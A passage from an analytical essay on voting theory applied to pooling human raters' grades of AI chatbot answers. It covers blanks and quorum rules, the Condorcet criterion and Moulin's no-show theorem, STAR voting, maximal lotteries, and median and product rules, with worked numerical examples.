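Small samples can easily produce the wrong winner. In the chatbot case, Q won on complete ballots with an average of 8.4, against 6 for P. Suppose the developer shows each answer to only two of the five raters, chosen independently for each answer. Q's average is always between 8 and 9. P averages 10 if both its raters come from the three who like it, which happens in 30% of draws, and R averages 10 in 10% of draws. Q wins only when neither happens, which is 63% of the time. P's average is still correct in expectation, because it is 10 in 30% of draws, 5 in 60% and 0 in 10%, for an expected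 value of 6.

For the same reason, duplicate answers can change the winner when ballots are incomplete. Suppose half of a large pool of raters would give an answer 10 and the other half 0, while everyone would give a rival answer 8. If the developer lists four paraphrases of the first answer and shows each to two random raters, each paraphrase has a one-in-four chance of averaging 10. There is a 68% chance that at least one does and beats the rival. With complete ballots, all four would average 5 and lose.

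The participation failure looks less like a paradox if the blanks are random. The new rater's 5 is then evidence that A's first two grades were high by chance, so A's estimate should fall. The developer's mistake was to declare a winner based on two grades. More grades make such reversals rarer, and a balanced design, in which every option has the same number of grades within each batch, removes them. The averages then rank the options in the same order as the totals, before and after pooling, so consistency holds. Participation also holds for any new rater who grades both options being compared.

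### Blanks that raters choose

*Blanks (Xs)*, a page by the Center for Range Voting, an advocacy group, defends leaving blanks out of the average with an analogy. Someone wants to know the sum of 5,000 rolled dice, but 4,000 of them are under the couch. The sensible estimate extrapolates from the 1,000 visible dice instead of counting the others as zero. That is right as long as the hidden dice are like the visible ones. But the same page says that few voters know how good a judge is, and its example of those who do is people who have been in the judge's courtroom, who are not a random sample of the electorate.

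Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, study cases where people's willingness to give a rating depends on what the rating would be. In their simplest example, half the raters would give 1 and half would give 2, so the true average is 1.5. Everyone who would give 1 does so, but those who would give 2 report it only with probability q. The average of the reported ratings tends towards (1 + 2q)/(1 + q), which is 1.2 if q is a quarter. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because the new ones skip the question at the same rates.

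Guo and colleagues propose two corrections, both of which assume that the analyst knows a lower limit, q, on the probability that any rater reports. One correction, for cases where the number of potential raters is unknown, takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest true averages that could have produced the observed ratings. They prove that with unlimited raters no other method has a smaller worst-case error. On a 0-to-10 scale with q at one half, their formula puts that error at 1.67 points, only 0.05 points less than the worst-case error of a plain average under the same assumptions.

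The other correction applies when the number of potential raters is known. It fills in the missing ratings with a mix of the lowest and highest possible ratings, in proportions that depend on how many people gave each.

They tested both on hotel ratings, using 96,646 private survey answers as the truth and 47,820 online reviews as the visible ratings. On a scale compressed to seven points, the true average was 5.53 and the plain average of the reviews was 5.75. The midpoint method gave 5.66, which removed about two fifths of the error. The mixture method gave 6.03, worse than no correction at all. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the mixture method guards against extreme cases, while real ratings are spread more smoothly. The result isn't encouraging for AI developers, who usually know how many raters saw an answer and skipped it, which is the situation the mixture method is for.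 It would probably be safer to collect grades from a random sample of the raters who skipped.

### The repairs

Score-voting advocates have mostly worried about a different consequence of blanks, which is that an unknown candidate with a few fanatical supporters can win. Under a plain average, an option that one rater grades 10 and everyone else leaves blank averages 10, so no option with a lower average can beat it. Shentrup (2015) started an online discussion, *Eric Sanders proposes a new quorum system*, in which another advocate, Andy Jennings, compared six rules for handling this problem. He tested them for ordinary participation and for the much weaker condition that a new ballot giving A the top grade and B the bottom grade must never change the winner from A to B.

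The table adds a seventh rule that came up later. S is an option's total, n is the number of raters who graded it, and N is the number of raters overall. The last two columns assume that the lowest grade is 0 and that the new rater grades both A and B.

| Rule | Score | Can an honest ballot backfire? | Can a ballot of 10 and 0 backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | S/n | Yes | No |
| Blanks as zero | S | No | No |
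| Minimum number of grades | S/n, if n is large enough | Yes | Yes |
| Half the top total | S/n, if S is at least half the highest S | Yes | No |
| Soft quorum | (S + kc)/(n + k) | Yes | No |
| Confidence bound | Low estimate of the true average | Yes | No |
| Sanders's imputation | (S/N)(2 − n/N) | Yes | No |

Counting blanks as zero makes every ballot complete, so all the proofs apply again. STAR Voting, a campaign for a voting rule with a runoff between the two options with the highest totals, does this. It argues that averages would give little-known candidates with a few strong supporters an unfair advantage over well-known ones with a much larger base. The Fedora Project's *Elections guide* (2024) prescribes the same for elections to the governing bodies of Fedora, a free operating system. Voters there grade candidates from 0 to 3, and 0 means "least or no preference".

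In *"No opinion" option not available in voting tool*, a Fedora voter, jorton, objected that a voting system has to let people abstain. The project replied that its rule was a recognised form of range voting and pointed to a page of the Center for Range Voting, *Why the "quorum rule"*. But that page lists the rule under "bad behavior" because it works against lesser-known candidates, not just worse ones.

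In AI data the bias could be much worse, because the developer decides how many raters see each answer. An answer that 500 raters grade 1 gets 500 points and beats an answer that 50 raters grade 9, which gets 450. In the 2016 part of the discussion, Smith illustrated another danger with a vote on which food is the worst. Everyone who has eaten a deadly mushroom would give it the top grade for badness, but so few people have eaten one that a hamburger might get a higher total. A developer who asks raters how harmful each answer is, and counts blanks as zero, would similarly conclude that rarely shown answers are safe.

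Myerson's theorem about consistent rules also covers ballots with blanks, so under its conditions the points from each ballot can't depend on anyone else's. A rule can count a blank as 0, as 5, or as the average of that rater's other grades, but not as the average grade the other raters gave the option. Leaving blanks out of the average has the same effect as filling them in with that average grade, so the theorem's conditions rule it out.

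Requiring a minimum number of grades can stop a little-known option from winning with a high average from a few raters, but it also means that a grade of zero can make an option win. Suppose the minimum is ten. A has twenty grades that average 7, and B has nine grades of 9, so B is ineligible and A wins. A new rater then gives A 10 and B 0. The zero is B's tenth grade, so B becomes eligible and wins with an average of 8.1 against A's 7.14. Debian, another software project, compares options in pairs, and *Quorum in the Debian Voting System* finds a similar effect in its voting rules. With a minimum for each option, an extra vote in favour of an option can make it lose.

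Requiring a minimum number of grades also invites collusion. *Why the 'half' cutoff in rule d?* describes how the Center for Range Voting repeatedly changed its minimum. It first required grades from half the voters. But if A and B each have 26% support and C has 48%, the supporters of A and B can disqualify C by leaving it blank. Neither side has a reason to break the deal, since nobody has to give a rival a good grade. The Center lowered the threshold to 33%, then to 25%, and made the 25% relative to the number of grades received by the candidate with the most. Then Abd ul-Rahman Lomax pointed out that 26% of voters could write in a candidate whom the rest hadn't thought to oppose. The current version requires a candidate's total to be at least half of the highest total.

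This version passes the weaker test. Smith at first thought it failed, but Jennings pointed out that a grade of 0 adds nothing to an option's total and so can't lift it over the threshold. The version still fails the ordinary participation test. Suppose A has twelve 8s (96 points) and B has five 9s (45 points). B falls short of the 48 points it needs, so A wins. If a new rater gives A a 10 and B a 9, B's total rises to 54 and the threshold rises to 53. B then wins with an average of 9 to A's 8.15, even though the new rater preferred A.

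The half-total rule also violates independence on fixed ballots, which the plain average satisfies. If A has eleven 8s and B has five 9s, B qualifies with 45 points against a threshold of 44, and wins. If thirty raters then grade a new option C at 4, its 120 points raise the threshold to 60, so B no longer qualifies and A wins. C has the lowest average of the three, and no grade for A or B has changed.

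The *soft quorum* avoids a cut-off by giving every option k dummy grades of value c, usually 0, before taking the average. With ten dummy zeros, a single 10 yields a score of only 0.91. The formula is the same as shrinking each average towards c, by a lot if the option has few grades and by very little if it has many. When c is 0, a small k makes the rule behave like an average and a very large k makes it behave like a total. (OpenAI has used a different formula that also lies between the two.)

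An honest ballot can still make the rater's preferred option lose. Suppose each option's average includes five dummy zeros. Ten 9s give A a score of 90/15 = 6, and a hundred grades averaging 6.2 give B 620/105 = 5.90, so A leads. A new rater who gives A 3 and B 2 lowers A to 93/16 = 5.81 and B to 622/106 = 5.87, so B wins.

Jennings liked the rule but disliked having to choose k, because the choice can decide the winner. In another discussion, at the Center for Election Science, a contributor gave an example with two well-known candidates. Joe averages 4.51 from 950 voters and Sally averages 4.5 from 1,000, but adding fifty dummy zeros to each candidate's scores puts Sally ahead. Smith imagined letting the candidates propose values of k and using the median. With two major parties and at least three small ones, the small parties would get k = 0, so candidates would be ranked by their plain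 averages. With two major parties and at most one small one, the major parties would push k as high as possible, so candidates would in effect be ranked by their total scores.

When blanks are random, c and k can be chosen less arbitrarily. The usual statistical method sets c to the average over all options, and k to the variance of grades within an option divided by the variance of the options' true averages. If the standard deviations are 3 points within options and 1 point between them, k is 3²/1² = 9. This method gives the smallest expected squared error of any formula of this type, but because c depends on every option's grades, adding an option can reverse the order of two others.

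Confidence-bound rules rank options by the lower end of the range in which the true average probably lies. The version that Jennings considered uses the Wilson interval, a formula for yes-or-no data. He believed that it failed participation but hadn't proved it. It does fail if grades are divided by 10 and the interval is the usual 95% one. Suppose A has ten 9s and B has a hundred grades averaging 6.9. On the original scale, A's bound is 5.96 and B's is 5.94, so A leads. A new rater who gives A 5 and B 4 lowers A's bound to 5.71 and B's to 5.91, so B wins even though the rater graded A higher. Jennings also doubted that the formula suits graded ballots. It treats a 7 as a mixture of 10s and 0s, and so exaggerates the uncertainty about an option that everyone grades 7.

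Imputation fills each blank with a guess. Eric Sanders proposed guessing the option's average grade multiplied by the share of voters who graded it. If 90% of voters grade an option and the average is 6, each blank becomes 5.4 and the final score is 5.94. Jennings found a counterexample with ten voters. A has one 10 and nine blanks and scores 1.9, while B has two 10s and eight 0s and scores 2. A new voter who gives A 5 and B 6 raises A to 2.48 and B to 2.36, so A wins even though the new voter prefers B. Sanders denied that his rule failed the participation criterion, conceded the point minutes later, and then argued that the criterion was irrelevant to a rule like his.

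Laraki and Varloot's guesses for missing grades depend on the rater as well as the option. If a jury's past grades show how severe it is, one can predict what it would have given candidates it never saw, which reduces the unfairness of drawing a harsh jury. This addresses the cause of the Simpson's paradox example, but only where raters have graded enough of the same options to distinguish a harsh rater from a bad option. Once the missing grades are filled in, Laraki and Varloot take a middle grade, or the grade at some other rank, instead of the average because they consider averages too easy to manipulate.

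The advocates never agreed on a rule. Jennings preferred plain totals because he didn't want to give up the participation criterion, which very few voting rules satisfy. He also worried that the people who grade a candidate might all belong to one party. Smith would rather give up the criterion. He argued that if even 20% of the population grades something, their average is about as reliable as any assessment will ever be.

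Smith also thought that large elections need no quorum, because many voters give unknown candidates a zero to be safe. In a 2004 exit poll with seven candidates, voters gave nearly three zeros per ballot, and over 70% more zeros than blanks. On that poll's scale of 0 to 99, a candidate whom 5% of voters love and the rest don't know would average 9.4 if half of the rest gave a zero. Smith accepted that this protection doesn't cover write-in candidates, since voters can't mark down someone whose name they haven't seen. An AI answer that a developer has shown to only two raters has the same advantage as a write-in.

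## When the majority's choice loses: the Condorcet criterion and its price

Complete ballots prevent the failures that blanks cause, but score voting can still reject a Condorcet winner. In the chatbot case, P (give a verdict) is the Condorcet winner, but Q (set out both sides) has the highest total. Majority rule counts only which option each rater prefers, while score voting also counts by how much. The three raters who prefer P give it a combined 6 points more than Q, but the two who prefer Q give it a combined 18 points more than P, so Q wins.

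A Condorcet winner loses to a rival on totals whenever the minority's margins for the rival add up to more than the majority's margins for the Condorcet winner. How large a majority can lose depends on the scale. With whole-number grades from 0 to 10, the smallest margin is 1 and the largest is 10, so a rival can beat any majority smaller than ten elevenths, or about 91%. On a scale from 0 to 3, the limit is three quarters. Approval voting has only two grades, so all margins are the same size, but a Condorcet winner can still lose because raters who only slightly prefer it may approve of its rival too.

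### Strength of feeling against numbers

Defenders of totals can point out that choosing P would spare three raters a loss of 2 points each but give two others an answer they graded 0. Q is nobody's worst option, and nobody grades it below 8. On this view, a majority with a mild preference shouldn't be able to impose an answer that a minority finds unacceptable, especially when the chatbot has to serve all of them.

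Halpern and colleagues similarly observe that the Borda rule tends to favour compromise answers over answers with a narrower majority behind them. Critics of Borda complain that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones, and they could say the same of Q. In this example, though, Borda selects P rather than the compromise, Q. P gets 6 points, Q gets 5 and R gets 4, because rankings don't show that the three raters barely mind Q.

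Adding up grades doesn't guarantee a minority any protection, though. If four raters grade one answer 10 and another 6, and a fifth grades them 0 and 10, the first answer wins 40 to 34, no matter how unacceptable the fifth rater finds it.

The case for majority rule is easier to see with only two options.

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three raters | 6 | 4 |
| Each of two raters | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 32 |

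T wins by 32 to 18, although three of the five raters prefer S. T isn't a compromise like Q, because two raters get an answer they graded 10 and the other three get one they graded 4. Majority rule also has virtually every property one could want when there are only two options, as Brandt and colleagues note in their paper on three-candidate elections. The only reason to override the majority here is the size of the margins.

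The developer can't check those sizes. The three raters may be nearly indifferent between S and T, or they may care a lot and avoid the ends of the scale out of habit. If they had graded S 10 and T 0, S would have won by 30 to 20. A similar change wouldn't make P win in the chatbot case, where Q still leads by 40.5 to 30 after every ballot is stretched to run from 0 to 10. So the argument from strength of feeling is fairly convincing for Q and much weaker for T.

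Raters also have a reason to misreport. The three who prefer P could lower their grades for Q from 8 to 0, which would cut Q's total to 18 and make P the winner with 30. Strategic voters can elect the Condorcet winner in this way. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin prove that majority rule is the only voting rule that resists such tactics, satisfies independence, respects unanimity, treats all voters equally and all options equally, and is decisive. An extension of majority rule keeps all these properties wherever majority preferences can't form a cycle.

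Majoritarians and defenders of score totals also disagree about what it means to count people equally. Everyone has the same ballot under score voting, but each of the two raters who prefer T has five times as much influence on the choice between S and T as each of the other three. A majoritarian wants everyone to have the same influence on every comparison. A defender of totals can reply that ignoring the strength of preferences isn't neutral either, because it treats a slight preference and a serious objection as equal.

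The majoritarian's last argument is that Q has less legitimacy than P. According to Brandt and colleagues, the usual reason for choosing a Condorcet winner is that a coordinated majority could overthrow any other choice. If a developer publishes Q as the public's choice, critics can truthfully say that most of the people it consulted would vote to replace Q with P.

### When no option beats all the others

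The argument about standing assumes that some option is safe from replacement, but in a majority cycle every option loses to another by majority vote. The three rankings that caused problems for relative graders are also the standard example of such a cycle, as in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | A | B | C |
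| Second rater | B | C | A |
| Third rater | C | A | B |

The first and third raters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so a majority always wants to replace whichever option the developer adopts. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, describes the worry that such a system might be forced into continuous change.

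The Condorcet criterion requires nothing when there is no Condorcet winner, so every rule that satisfies it needs a second principle for that case. For three options, Condorcet proposed disregarding the narrowest of the three majorities. In a five-voter example from Brandt and colleagues, two voters rank A over B over C, one ranks B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. A beats B by 4 to 1, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 3 to 2. The last two majorities are equally narrow. Disregarding C's majority over A makes A the winner, and disregarding B's majority over C makes C the winner, so Condorcet's proposal leaves A and C tied.

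The *maximin* rule extends this idea to longer lists by choosing the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. It also leaves A and C tied, but a refinement called leximin picks A because A's other result is better than C's. Black's rule chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda rule. In the three-rater cycle, every option wins one comparison and loses the other, both by 2 to 1, so a rule that uses only rankings and treats all raters equally and all options equally must declare a three-way tie or draw lots.

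### Moulin's theorem

Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, every rule that meets the Condorcet criterion violates participation, meaning that in some elections a voter would do better to stay home than to vote honestly. With three or fewer options, maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties satisfies both criteria.

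Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number of voters to 12. They wrote the two criteria as one long logical formula and used a computer to search for a contradiction. The resulting proof is short enough to follow by hand. A slightly adapted version begins with ten voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
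| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |

A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner and the rule may choose any of the four. If we exchange A with D and B with C, we get the same ten ballots. So we only need to rule out A and B as winners, because the same argument with the names exchanged rules out D and C.

Under the participation criterion, adding a voter can't change the winner to one that voter likes less, and removing a voter can't change the winner to one that voter likes more.

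1. Two voters with the ranking A, B, C, D join. The winner must still be A or B.
2. Suppose it is A. Two voters with the ranking B, D, C, A leave. They like A least, so A must still win. A voter with the ranking A, C, D, B joins, and again A must still win. But C now beats every other option by 6 to 5, so the Condorcet criterion requires C.
3. The winner after step 1 must therefore be B. A voter with the ranking D, C, A, B leaves, and B must still win. Two voters with the ranking C, A, B, D leave, and the winner must now be B or D.
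4. If it is B, two voters with the ranking B, A, D, C join, and B must still win. But A now beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
5. If it is D, a voter with the ranking A, B, C, D leaves and three with the ranking D, C, B, A join, so D must still win. But B now beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

Every case ends in a contradiction. The proof also covers more than four options, because one can put the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot. Collecting grades instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. If all voters grade the four options 10, 7, 3 and 0 in order of preference, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, so the proof applies unchanged.

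Twelve voters is the minimum for four options, because the computer produced a rule that meets both criteria for up to 11. The rule is a table with no simple formula. It lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible patterns of head-to-head results, and maximin would allow that winner in 99.8% of them. A panel of eleven raters choosing among four answers could in principle use it.

The criterion conflicts with consistency in even smaller groups. In their three-candidate paper, Brandt and colleagues show that, with three options, a rule can satisfy both with up to seven voters but not with eight or more.

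*Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions* (Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel, 2019) uses calculations and simulations to measure how often a voter would get a better result by abstaining. It covers six Condorcet rules under several models of how preferences are distributed. With four options, the paradox occurred in fewer than 4% of cases for five of the six rules. The exception was Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins and ignores their size. The paradox became much more likely as the number of options grew, which matters for developers with long lists of candidate answers. Under maximin, a single voter can gain by abstaining only if there is no Condorcet winner when they vote. This drawback of the criterion is therefore small where majorities are coherent and larger where they form cycles.

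A weaker condition than full participation is that adding a ballot that ranks the current winner first can't make that option lose. Maximin meets this condition, but it can choose a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses to every other option head to head. In *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, Holliday (2026) proves that no ranking rule can meet this condition, always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists, never choose a Condorcet loser, and ensure that one extra ballot could break any tie in favour of any of the tied options. This remains impossible even if breaking a tie may take more extra ballots, up to any fixed number.

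Score voting satisfies participation and consistency, which is possible because it doesn't guarantee that the majority's choice wins. It can even choose a Condorcet loser, such as T in the two-option example.

### STAR voting

STAR, short for "score then automatic runoff", is designed to count both how strongly voters prefer an option and how many prefer it. Voters grade the options, usually from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals become finalists. The winner is the finalist that more voters graded above the other. In the chatbot case the finalists are Q with 42 points and P with 30. P, the Condorcet winner, wins the runoff by three raters to two, whereas plain score voting would choose Q.

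The rule remains monotonic because raising the winner's grade leaves it in the runoff against the same opponent, where it can't do worse. But several other properties depended on choosing the winner by adding up grades, and with a runoff the totals alone no longer decide the winner.

Of the properties lost, immunity to duplicates matters most for language models. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of Q that every rater grades one point below Q. The paraphrase gets 37 points and replaces P as a finalist, so Q wins even though no rater has changed any grade. This also violates independence. A long list with many versions of each answer would often produce the same kind of winner as plain score voting.

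Participation fails because a new rater can change who reaches the runoff. If the chatbot panel doubles to ten raters, with the same opinions in the same proportions, the totals are 84 for Q, 60 for P and 52 for R, and P beats Q in the runoff by 6 to 4. An eleventh rater then grades R 10, P 1 and Q 0. R moves ahead of P by 62 to 61 and faces Q in the runoff, which Q wins by 6 to 5. The new rater preferred P to Q, but their ballot changed the winner from P to Q.

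Consistency fails in a similar way. Suppose the original five raters form one group and three other raters form a second. In the second group, two raters give P 5, Q 0 and R 4, and the third rater gives P 0, Q 0 and R 10.

| | P | Q | R | Runoff | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30 | 42 | 26 | P beats Q 3–2 | P |
| Second group | 10 | 0 | 18 | P beats R 2–1 | P |
| Both groups | 40 | 42 | 44 | R beats Q 5–3 | R |

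Each group chooses P on its own, but together they choose R. P is the Condorcet winner of the combined group, which prefers it to R by 5 to 3 and to Q by 5 to 2, with one rater indifferent. P loses because it doesn't reach the runoff. So STAR gives up participation and consistency but still doesn't fully satisfy the Condorcet criterion.

STAR Voting's *Voting Method Criteria* points out that no method can pass every test and argues for balancing competing aims instead of marking each rule pass or fail. That is reasonable if the failures are rare. In AI work, though, near-duplicates are common enough that a developer would at least need to merge them before the runoff.

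### Maximal lotteries

Another way to combine majority rule with some form of participation is to use a rule that assigns each option a probability of winning. Germain Kreweras first considered the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

Let m(x, y) be the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p gives each option x a probability p(x), and it is a *maximal lottery* if, for every option y,

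Σₓ p(x) · m(x, y) ≥ 0

This means that no single option has a majority over the lottery on average. The maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability 1, so it always selects P in the chatbot case. In the three-rater cycle, it gives each option probability one third.

The maximal lottery is less obvious for the five-voter cycle, where A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 1. It gives A and B a probability of ⅕ each and C a probability of ⅗. Its expected margin against A, for example, is ⅕ × (−3) from B plus ⅗ × 1 from C, which adds up to zero. Leximin chose A on the same ballots.

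A maximal lottery always exists. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, explain this by treating the margins as payoffs in a two-player game. Each player names an option, and the player who names y pays m(x, y) to the player who names x. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in this game, as choosing at random is in rock-paper-scissors. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games always have an optimal strategy. If the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally, there is only one maximal lottery.

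Brandl and Brandt also prove that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule on rankings with two properties. First, if two groups both select a lottery, the pooled group selects it too. Second, if an option has several versions that are ranked next to each other on every ballot, the versions split the probability the option would have had alone, in the proportions the rule would choose if they were the only options. No ranking rule that avoids randomness can combine the first property with even a weaker form of the second.

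The participation guarantee comes from *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015), which compares two lotteries, p and q, by imagining one draw from each. A rater's score for p against q is the probability that they prefer the draw from p minus the probability that they prefer the draw from q. If a group joins, the sum of its members' scores for the new lottery against the old one is never negative.

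To prove the guarantee, let p be the maximal lottery with the newcomers and q the one without them. Among all the raters, p scores at least zero against q, because p is maximal for them. Among the original raters, p scores at most zero against q, because q is maximal for them. Among the newcomers, p's score against q is the first score minus the second, so it is at least zero. As with score voting, the guarantee holds because each person's contribution adds to the rest. Moulin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that always name a single winner.

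But the guarantee is weaker than the one score voting gives. Suppose six raters form a cycle, with two for each of the three rankings in the earlier example, so each option has probability one third. A seventh rater joins who ranks A first, C second and B last. The margins are now the same as in the five-voter cycle, so the probability of A, the new rater's favourite, falls to one fifth and C's rises to three fifths. If the new rater grades A 10, C 1 and B 0, their expected grade falls from 3.67 to 2.6. Brandl and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because a draw from the new lottery is exactly as likely to be better for this rater than a draw from the old one as it is to be worse.

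A different lottery rule wouldn't remove the problem. Holliday shows that any lottery rule that always elects Condorcet winners and never elects Condorcet losers must sometimes make an option less likely to win when a voter who ranks it first joins. Brandt, Geist and Peters considered a stronger form of participation, under which joining never lowers a voter's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with their ranking. They found that with at least four options and at least 12 voters, no lottery rule can satisfy both this condition and the Condorcet criterion.

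Maximal lotteries don't protect minorities either. *Fair welfare share* requires that each of n people get at least 1/n of the highest expected utility that any outcome could give them. *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017) notes that maximal lotteries fail this requirement. In the chatbot case, each rater's fair share would be 2 points, but P wins with certainty and two raters get 0. If someone objects to majority rule because it ignores how strongly those two raters feel, the same objection applies to maximal lotteries.

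A developer who used a probabilistic voting rule would also have to decide what the probabilities apply to. The developer could draw once and train the model on the winning option. The model would then behave consistently, but chance would have settled a dispute that affects every user. Or the model could vary its behaviour from one conversation to the next. This is technically natural because language models already assign probabilities to their possible responses, and some training methods aim at maximal lotteries.

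If P, Q and R had the probabilities from the five-voter cycle, with R in C's place, users who asked the same question about a political dispute would get a verdict a fifth of the time, a discussion of both sides a fifth of the time, and a refusal the rest of the time. Variation like this may be harmless in matters of tone, but it is harder to defend in a rule about when to refuse medical questions, because two people with the same need would get different treatment. It also makes compliance harder to test, because a tester would have to estimate frequencies over many runs instead of checking a single response. Even supporters of the method expect resistance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes a remark that nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but that the public would first have to be consulted, and perhaps educated, about it.

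## Other ways to combine the same grades: medians, products and the worst-off

STAR and maximal lotteries add majority comparisons. A developer can also keep the grades and change only the arithmetic that turns an option's grades into one score. The *median* is the middle of an option's sorted grades. A *trimmed mean* leaves out each option's highest and lowest grade and averages the rest. *Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the grades. The *lowest-grade rule* scores an option by the worst grade anyone gave it. The results below are for the chatbot case, where P gives a verdict, Q sets out both sides and R declines.

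| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner | Winner if one of R's two supporters gives Q a 0 | Participation and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 8.4 | 5.2 | Q | Q | Yes |
| Median | 10 | 8 | 2 | P | P | No |
| Trimmed mean | 6.67 | 8.33 | 4.67 | Q | Q | No |
| Product | 0 | 41,472 | 800 | Q | R | Yes |
| Lowest grade | 0 | 8 | 2 | Q | R | Yes |

All five rules score an option from that option's grades alone. On complete ballots with fixed grades, they therefore satisfy independence and are immune to exact duplicates, and raising an option's grade can't hurt it. None of them always chooses the Condorcet winner, although the median does here. P wins on the median because three of the five raters gave it a 10, which makes its median 10 whatever the other two gave it.

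### Majority judgment

The best-known median rule is *majority judgment*. In *Judge: Don't Vote!*, Balinski and Laraki (2014) have voters grade each candidate in words, on a seven-grade scale from "Outstanding" to "To Reject". A candidate's score is the median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of voters is even. Ties are common because only seven medians are possible. To break a tie, the rule removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, reports that about 400,000 people used majority judgment in a French left-wing primary in January 2022.

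One argument for using the median is that grades are words in a common language, not quantities. Doctors measure pain from 0 to 10, with a description for each number, but going from 2 to 3 isn't necessarily the same increase in pain as going from 8 to 9. Adding the numbers treats those steps as equal, while the median depends only on the order of the grades. Cubing every grade moves P's total above Q's, but no relabelling that keeps the grades in order can change which option has the highest median.

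Raters still have to mean roughly the same thing by "Good". Balinski and Laraki admit that no practical experiment tests this directly. They point to indirect evidence, such as party supporters giving their own leaders markedly higher grades in primaries than voters give candidates in general elections. This suggests voters don't simply spread their grades across the whole scale whoever is listed, but it doesn't show that two voters mean the same thing by the same grade.

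The other main argument for the median is that it limits what one exaggerating rater can do. If a rater's grade is already above or below the median, moving it further away doesn't change the median, but it does change the average. As *Deepest Voting* explains, the median minimises the sum of the distances to the raters' grades, while the average minimises the sum of the squared distances, which gives extreme grades more influence.

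Balinski and Laraki illustrate the difference with the grades that nine judges gave the six leading men at a 2001 figure skating championship. If averages had decided the order, each judge could have obtained their preferred order of all six by changing their grades. Under majority judgment, no judge could have changed the first two places, and two judges could have changed nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues' Median-of-MLEs applies the idea to AI by taking the median of separate estimates of the raters' preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe this method as approximately proof against misreporting.

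The protection is weaker when opinion is split. P's grades are 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0. If one of its three supporters switches to 0, P's median falls from 10 to 0, while its average falls only from 6 to 4. Medians also don't rule out tactical grading. If B leads A and a rater thinks A is better, that rater may be able to raise A's median or lower B's, but never both.

A median can also go against nearly the whole panel. In an example adapted from Balinski and Laraki, five raters give A and B these grades:

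| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two raters | 6 | 8 |
| One rater | 6 | 4 |
| Each of two raters | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 6 | 4 |

Four of the five prefer B, which also has the higher total (28 to 22), but A wins on the median. Balinski and Laraki call such cases extremely artificial. They also ask why a majority that prefers B should count for more than the majorities that think A deserves at least a 6 and B at most a 4.

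The median's failure to satisfy the participation criterion is harder to dismiss. Suppose three raters grade A and B, and then two more raters join, both of whom prefer A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0 | 0 |
| Second rater | 5 | 4 |
| Third rater | 6 | 10 |
| Median of three | 5 | 4 |
| Each of two newcomers | 10 | 9 |
| Median of five | 6 | 9 |

A was winning with a median of 5 to B's 4, but the newcomers' grades raise the medians to 6 and 9, so B wins. Two high grades move each median up one place, and the next grade up is 6 for A but a newcomer's 9 for B. The median also fails consistency, because A leads in both groups but loses when the developer pools them.

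Balinski and Laraki accept that this can happen but give several reasons not to worry about it. In a large election it is less likely than a tie under plurality, and in a small jury every judge has to take part anyway. It also requires a newcomer to grade both options high or both low. If the newcomer gives A at least its current median and gives B less than that, A stays ahead of B. Newcomers may also care about more than who wins, and their grades still move each option's final grade towards their own opinion. Laraki and Varloot similarly define participation for each option separately. They require that a rater never get a final grade closer to their own by leaving the option blank, and the median meets this requirement.

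These replies suit elections better than AI work, where a developer may have only a few raters for each answer and add more later. If a model has produced two good answers, many of the new raters will grade both high. A very short scale would help, since *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) notes that the failure can't occur with only three grades.

Trimmed means are a compromise between the average and the median, and sports juries often use them to limit manipulation. If one of R's supporters gives Q a 0, the trimmed mean discards it, and Q's score falls only from 8.33 to 8. Laraki objects that trimming produces many ties, and describes majority judgment as trimming taken as far as possible. Trimmed means also fail participation. In the example above, adding just the first newcomer turns A's 5 to 4 lead into a 6.5 to 5.5 win for B. Trimming also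 discards a lone 0 even if it came from the only rater who noticed that an answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug.

### Products, lowest grades and vetoes

Products and lowest grades, by contrast, give the unhappiest raters extra weight. Under a product, doubling one rater's grade from 2 to 4 counts as much as doubling another's from 5 to 10. Multiplying positive grades is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the proofs of participation and consistency carry over from score voting. The lowest-grade rule also has both properties. If A's lowest grade is above B's and a new rater prefers A, A's lowest grade will still be above B's.

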